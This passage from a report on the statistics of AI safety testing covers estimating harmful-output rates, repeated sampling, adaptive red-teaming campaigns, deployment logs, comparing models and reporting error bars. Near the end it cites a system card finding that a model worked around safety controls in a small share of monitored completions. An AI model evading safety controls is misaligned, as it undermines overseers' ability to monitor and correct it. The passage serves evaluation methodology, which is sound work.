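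Changing the history while keeping the task fixed gives better evidence that earlier outputs affect later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of errors in a model's earlier turns and measured accuracy on a fixed later turn. More errors led to lower accuracy, even in larger models. Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) removed failed actions from agents' histories, which improved their later success.

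Earlier errors can also change which prompts are difficult. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave models 50 attempts at each problem, with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For the open model Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between per-problem accuracy with and without these errors was 0.30 after two wrong answers and about zero after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.73 after two. A value of ρ from single-turn tests may therefore be a poor guide to longer conversations.

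An autocorrelation time is no longer useful if an agent cannot recover from a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three states: working correctly, carrying an error, and permanently failed. Its example uses a 3% chance per step of introducing an error and a 5% chance per step that an existing error becomes a permanent failure. If agents never correct errors, 11% of runs survive 100 steps, compared with 77% if they correct an existing error with probability 0.5 at each step. Once a run has failed, its remaining steps add no information about how often runs fail, so testers should record whether and when each run first failed.

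Testers should also examine the whole run, not only its last step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that 83.5% of failed runs ended with a step that looked correct.

### Adaptive testing campaigns

Human testers create another kind of dependence when they choose each prompt after reading the previous response. Kaur argues that a testing campaign run this way is one trial, however many prompts it contains. Replicating it means starting again with a different tester or random seed and no information shared between the campaigns.

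Suppose five independent campaigns of 100 prompts each produce no harmful response. Treating the 500 prompts as independent trials gives an upper limit of 0.6%. This is a valid limit on the average chance that the next prompt in a campaign succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Over 100 prompts, a 0.6% chance per prompt compounds to a 45% chance of at least one success, which is also the exact upper limit on a campaign's success rate after five failed campaigns. Reporting 0.6% as the limit on an attacker's chance of success over a whole campaign would therefore greatly understate it.

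Counting prompts is even less informative once a campaign has succeeded, because a tester who finds a weakness can keep using it. Sixty harmful responses in a campaign of 100 prompts may all come from one discovery.

One campaign can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign has a 90% chance of finding harm in an unsafe model and a 10% chance in an acceptable one. If it finds nothing, the odds shift towards the acceptable model by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much from a harm rate of 0.1% towards one of 0.05%. But if the campaign would find harm in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur recommends measuring the chance of finding harm in an unsafe model by using a model known to have the dangerous capability.

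Different testers may also try the same published attacks. Their campaigns then provide overlapping information even if the testers never speak to each other, so five campaigns may count as fewer than five independent trials.

### Deployment logs

A log of real use is ordered in time but is rarely stationary. Suppose a log contains a million independent labels, and a model update halfway through lowers the harmful-output rate from 3% to 1%. The average rate is 2%, which describes neither version. Because the rate is above this average in the first half and below it in the second, the labels have a sample autocorrelation of about 0.005 at every short lag, even though no response affected another.

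The usual estimators give very different results for such a log. Sokal's window would stop after about six lags and give an n_eff of around 940,000. Geyer's rule would keep adding small positive values over more than 100,000 lags and give an n_eff below 1,000. Splitting the log at the update removes the problem, and the 1% rate after the update is the one that applies to current users.

Responses to the same user form a group, and these groups vary widely in size, so a few heavy users can greatly reduce n_eff. Suppose we pick one of the million responses at random and count how many responses its user received. If this count averages 500 and responses to the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 51 and n_eff is about 20,000.

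Grouping by user does not account for events that affect many users at once, such as a new jailbreak that spreads online for several days. Analysts can instead use batch means with one batch per week, which also keeps differences between weekdays and weekends from looking like random variation. This works only if the model stays the same and most events fit within a week. With eight weeks between model updates, analysts have only eight averages, so their estimate of the standard error is rough.

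A complete, correctly labeled log gives last month's harmful-output rate exactly. Next month's rate is uncertain because users, events and the model may change. Data from a month without a major event also contain almost no information about how much such an event would raise the rate.

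## How should a test divide its budget, and what should it report?

Testers, unlike analysts of deployment logs, can choose how to divide their samples between new prompts and repeats. Repeats soon stop helping to estimate the prompt-population rate because n_eff cannot exceed J/ρ. New prompts keep improving the estimate, but someone has to write and check each one.

### The best number of repeats

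Let one response, including its grading, cost 1 unit, and let a new prompt cost c units. A test with J prompts and m repeats of each then costs J(c + m). If the budget is B, the testers can afford J = B/(c + m) prompts, and the variance of the prompt-population rate is

Var(ȳ) = [p(1 − p)/B] × (c + m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplying out the last two factors gives cρ + (1 − ρ) + mρ + c(1 − ρ)/m. Only the last two terms depend on m. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

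m = √[c × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a prompt costs as much as 50 responses, the best number of repeats per prompt is about 11 at ρ = 0.3 and 5 or 6 at ρ = 0.62, which is close to the ρ estimated for Qwen on AIRBench. For a given ρ, the best number doesn't depend on the harmful-output rate.

At these prices, the 200-prompt test costs 200 × (50 + 25), or 15,000 units. The table shows other ways to spend the same amount.

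| Repeats per prompt | Prompts | n_eff at ρ = 0.3 | n_eff at ρ = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294 | 294 | 294 |
| 2 | 288 | 443 | 356 |
| 5 | 272 | 618 | 391 |
| 11 | 245 | 674 | 374 |
| 25 | 200 | 610 | 315 |
| 100 | 100 | 326 | 160 |

Using 5 to 25 repeats gives an n_eff within about 20% of the maximum, so a rough guess at ρ is enough for planning. The cost ratio c can matter more. If an expert has to read every response, and reading one costs as much as writing a prompt, then c = 1 and the formula gives 1.5 repeats at ρ = 0.3. If the testers already have more prompts than they can afford to run, new prompts are free and one response to each is best.

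The same reasoning applies to prompt families. Suppose a new request costs 50 units and a new wording of it costs 5, with ρ = 0.3 and ρ_F = 0.16 as before. The best number of wordings is √[(50/5) × (ρ − ρ_F)/ρ_F], or about 3, and the best number of repeats of each is √[5 × (1 − ρ)/(ρ − ρ_F)], or 5. The earlier test with 40 requests, five wordings and 25 repeats would cost 8,000 units and have an n_eff of about 207. For the same money, testers could run 100 requests with three wordings and five repeats, which would raise n_eff to about 395.

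Miller's result for resampling is a special case of the variance formula. Drawing m responses per prompt instead of one multiplies the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/m. With Miller's evenly spread success probabilities, ρ is 1/3 and the factor is (1 + 2/m)/3. Two responses per prompt cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. At ρ = 0.62, repeats can cut the variance by at most 38%.

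Miller advises adding repeats until the noise left in each question's average is small compared with the differences between questions. With ρ = 1/3, this takes well over two repeats per question, whatever they cost. The allocation formula gives 10 repeats if a question costs 50 times as much as a response, but only one or two if the costs are equal.

### Finding prompts that can fail

Testers may need many more repeats to learn which prompts can fail. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, they need 299 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Doing this for all 200 prompts would take 59,800 responses.

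Testers who only want to collect as many failing prompts as possible should instead try many prompts a few times each. In the AIRBench study, five responses to each of 5,694 prompts found 771 that Qwen could fail. At 150 responses per prompt, the same 28,470 responses would have covered only 190 prompts and found about 52 that fail, based on the share of prompts observed to fail in the long run.

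The average failure rate can be low even when one prompt almost always fails. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three summaries of the same responses: the average rate, the number of prompts above a chosen rate, and the rate for the worst prompt. On 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, GPT-4o mini refused most prompts more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

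Kher and colleagues also choose prompts adaptively. Their program keeps a beta distribution for each prompt's rate and sends the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty in the number of prompts above the threshold. On two agent benchmarks, this needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than cycling through all the prompts. On JailbreakBench, it gave little advantage at a threshold of 95% refusals but needed 54% to 84% fewer responses at thresholds of 80% or lower.

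The threshold matters because confirming a very high refusal rate takes many responses. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, a prompt needs 58 refusals in a row before we can be 95% sure that its refusal rate exceeds 95%. For a rate above 80%, 13 are enough, and the program can then move on to the uncertain prompts.

That starting assumption would be a poor choice for estimating a low average rate, because giving each of the 200 prompts its own uniform prior adds one imaginary harmful and one imaginary harmless response per prompt. In the running example, this would raise the estimated rate from 2% to 5.6%. Fitting a beta distribution to all the prompts together avoids this.

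The most precise way to estimate the fixed-prompt rate is to give each prompt repeats in proportion to the standard deviation of its labels, √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], which is called Neyman allocation. If the testers knew in advance that only the 13 failing prompts could fail, they could use all 5,000 responses on those and cut the standard error from 0.17 to 0.04 percentage points. Since they don't know this, they have to estimate the standard deviations first. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes estimating them from a few initial responses to each question, then using the estimates to divide the rest of the budget. However, adapting the number of repeats to earlier results can bias the average downwards.

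When failures are rare, a prompt that shows none at first has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it gets no more responses. Suppose each prompt gets five initial responses, and any prompt with at least one failure gets 45 more. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of showing no failures in the first five, which leaves its estimated rate at zero. On average, its estimated rate is only 1.5%. Testers can remove this bias by giving every prompt some responses in the second stage and calculating the rate from that stage alone.

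### Comparing two models

If testers give two models different prompts, one model may get more of the difficult ones by chance. Using the same prompts largely removes this problem. Suppose both models have the same p and ρ, and let r be the correlation between their failure probabilities across prompts. With independent responses, the variance of the difference between their rates is

Var(ȳ_A − ȳ_B) = [2p(1 − p)/J] × [ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)/m]

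If each model gets separate prompts, r is zero, and the standard error of the difference in the running example is 0.80 percentage points. If both models answer the same 200 prompts and r = 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.42 points.

With one response per prompt, the second bracket is 1 − ρr. If r is positive, a higher ρ makes the comparison more precise, because more of the variation comes from prompts that both models share. The precision of each model's own estimated rate does not depend on ρ, since its design effect is 1.

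Comparing similar models also needs more repeats per prompt, because much of the variation between prompts cancels and randomness in the responses makes up more of what remains. With m responses from each model to each prompt, the best m is √[(c/2) × (1 − ρ)/(ρ(1 − r))]. At c = 50, ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.8, this is about 17, compared with 11 for a single rate.

Measurements on benchmarks that score correctness fit this pattern. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a model with 50% accuracy must differ from another by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant if their results are treated as unpaired. Pairing the results or averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to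 between 2 and 4. Wang's data don't include harmful-output rates, so the size of the gain in a safety test is uncertain.

To plan a comparison, testers can use Miller's sample-size formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the 5% significance level, they need

J = 7.85 × V/δ²

prompts, where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' average scores on one prompt. In the paired example above, V is about 0.0034, so 200 prompts can reliably detect a gap of about 1.2 percentage points. That is large for models that fail about 2% of the time.

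Miller's example contains an arithmetic error. It assumes two models with evenly spread scores, no randomness in the answers and a correlation of 0.5, and gives V as 1/9. The two variances add up to 1/6, and subtracting twice the covariance, 1/12, gives a V of 1/12. Pairing therefore halves the variance instead of cutting it by a third, and detecting a 3-point gap takes 727 questions instead of the published 969. In Miller's case of 198 questions with randomly sampled answers, the corrected V means that going from one to ten repeats lowers the smallest detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The published figures were 13.2 and 7.5.

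Detecting changes in rare harms takes much larger tests. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a 22.6% chance of detecting it. These figures assume independent results. If the two models' labels for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, a paired comparison would need a little over a quarter fewer prompts.

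Pairing requires each model's results on individual prompts, which developers often don't publish. Chandrahas (2026, *evalci*) had only overall accuracies for nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 exam questions, and therefore used an unpaired test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. A paired test might have found some of those three significant.

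### Methods that use fewer samples

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) predict the results of many attempts at a task from a few. Their method fits a mixture of up to four beta distributions to the number of successes on each task. The equivalent in a safety test would be predicting from five responses whether a prompt would produce any harmful output in 60 responses.

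They tested the mixture on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks with 80 recorded attempts per task. From only five attempts, they predicted two measures of success over 60 attempts. Compared with treating each task's observed success rate as its true probability, the mixture reduced the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points on one collection of competition maths problems, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on 3,600 graduate-level questions. Direct counting was more accurate when the testers already had as many attempts as the number they wanted to predict for.

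For 20 models on a 30-problem maths competition, every interval contained the model's result from 80 attempts. This is only weak evidence that the intervals are well calibrated. They were 25 to 30 points wide and allowed for uncertainty from the choice of problems, but the 80-attempt results came from the same 30 problems, so the intervals should contain them more than 95% of the time.

The method has a limitation that matters for rare harms. The number of failures in five responses depends only on the averages of pᵢ, pᵢ² and so on up to pᵢ⁵, so a five-response test cannot distinguish two populations of prompts that share these averages, even if they behave differently over 60 responses. Estimates for 60 responses therefore depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of pᵢ. The beta model, for example, underestimated the number of prompts that Gemma could fail.

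A test can also save responses by stopping once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a program from the UK AI Security Institute that updates a Bayesian model during the test. By default, the program stops the test when a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the rate with 97% probability under the model, is narrower than a chosen width. It also stops the test if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

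Pilditch tested the program on nine sets of results, each with about 200 items and ten repeats, using a target width of 5 percentage points. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned responses, and 59% to 84% for yes-or-no scores. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those from the full runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The later responses therefore barely changed the score, but this comparison doesn't test whether the intervals contain the true rate as often as they should. In a separate simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

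An interval 5 percentage points wide is also too imprecise for a rate near 2%. About 150 independent responses would be enough to reach that width, and on average only three would be harmful. The program has a safeguard that multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, but by default this applies only when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine main tests triggered it.

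If testers instead wanted an interval 1 point wide, they would need an n_eff of about 3,700. With 200 prompts and ρ = 0.3, n_eff can't exceed 667 however many repeats they add, so the interval would always be at least about 2.4 points wide.

The fixed-prompt rate also needs repeats because one response per prompt can estimate it well but doesn't show how much the result would change in another run. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, therefore run every task once, repeat a random subset, and use the number of disagreements between runs to calculate the interval. They tested this on recorded results for 880 coding tasks with five runs each, using 1,100 results to estimate the average of all 4,400. Their intervals were narrower than those from plain random sampling for 15 of 16 models and settings, by a median of 30.6%. On recorded agent runs, however, they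 were narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions. The method estimates the average for a fixed set of tasks, so a claim about other requests still requires new prompts.

### What developers report

None of the nine documents in Kaur's review gave ρ. Even when developers draw error bars, readers often can't tell what they mean. Arawjo (*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, 2026) found that in most recent charts from AI companies, the bars extended one standard error to either side or weren't clearly labeled. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, bars of one standard error contain the true value only about 68% of the time. The only report he found with 95% intervals came from METR, which evaluates AI models.

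Anthropic once labeled its error bars "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that this leaves the confidence level unclear. Taken literally, the label also describes resampling the answers to each problem while keeping the problems fixed, which measures the error in the fixed-prompt rate. In the running example, an error bar of one standard error for the fixed-prompt rate extends 0.17 percentage points to each side, while a 95% interval for the prompt-population rate extends 1.1 points.

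Readers also can't reliably judge a difference between models by checking whether their intervals overlap. Arawjo notes that when two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, well below the usual limit of 0.05. This applies to independent estimates, and the evidence may be even stronger if both models answered the same prompts. Developers should therefore report an interval for the difference.

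The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes most safety results in words. According to the summary, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. Readers can't tell from that phrase alone how large the increase was or whether it would appear on other prompts. The summary does mention error bars for a small difference in factual accuracy.

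The summary also reports that the model worked around safety controls in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Several completions can come from one session, so the uncertainty about this rate in future use also depends on how many sessions and users Anthropic monitored.

Kaur's reporting template has 22 items, including the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, chosen in advance. Developers could make most of the uncertainty calculations possible by publishing one table with the number of harmful responses to each prompt. They can replace the text of dangerous prompts with anonymous ID numbers and label each prompt's family. If each prompt keeps its ID across models, readers can also make paired comparisons.

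The following list covers the sampling uncertainty in a harmful-output rate. A test report should also name the model version and the judge, and give the judge's measured error rates.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target rate | Prompt-population rate, with a description of the population; fixed-prompt rate given separately |
| Unit | One response; 100 of 5,000 judged harmful |
| Number of prompts, J | 200 |
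| Repeats per prompt, m | 25 for every prompt, none missing |
| Prompt families | None; 200 separate requests with no shared templates |
| Seeds and temperature | A different seed for each response; temperature 1 |
| ρ and its uncertainty | 0.30, roughly 0.14 to 0.46 |
| Interval and method | 0.9% to 3.1%, a 95% t-interval from 200 prompt averages; 1.7% to 2.3% for these prompts only, from the variation within prompts |
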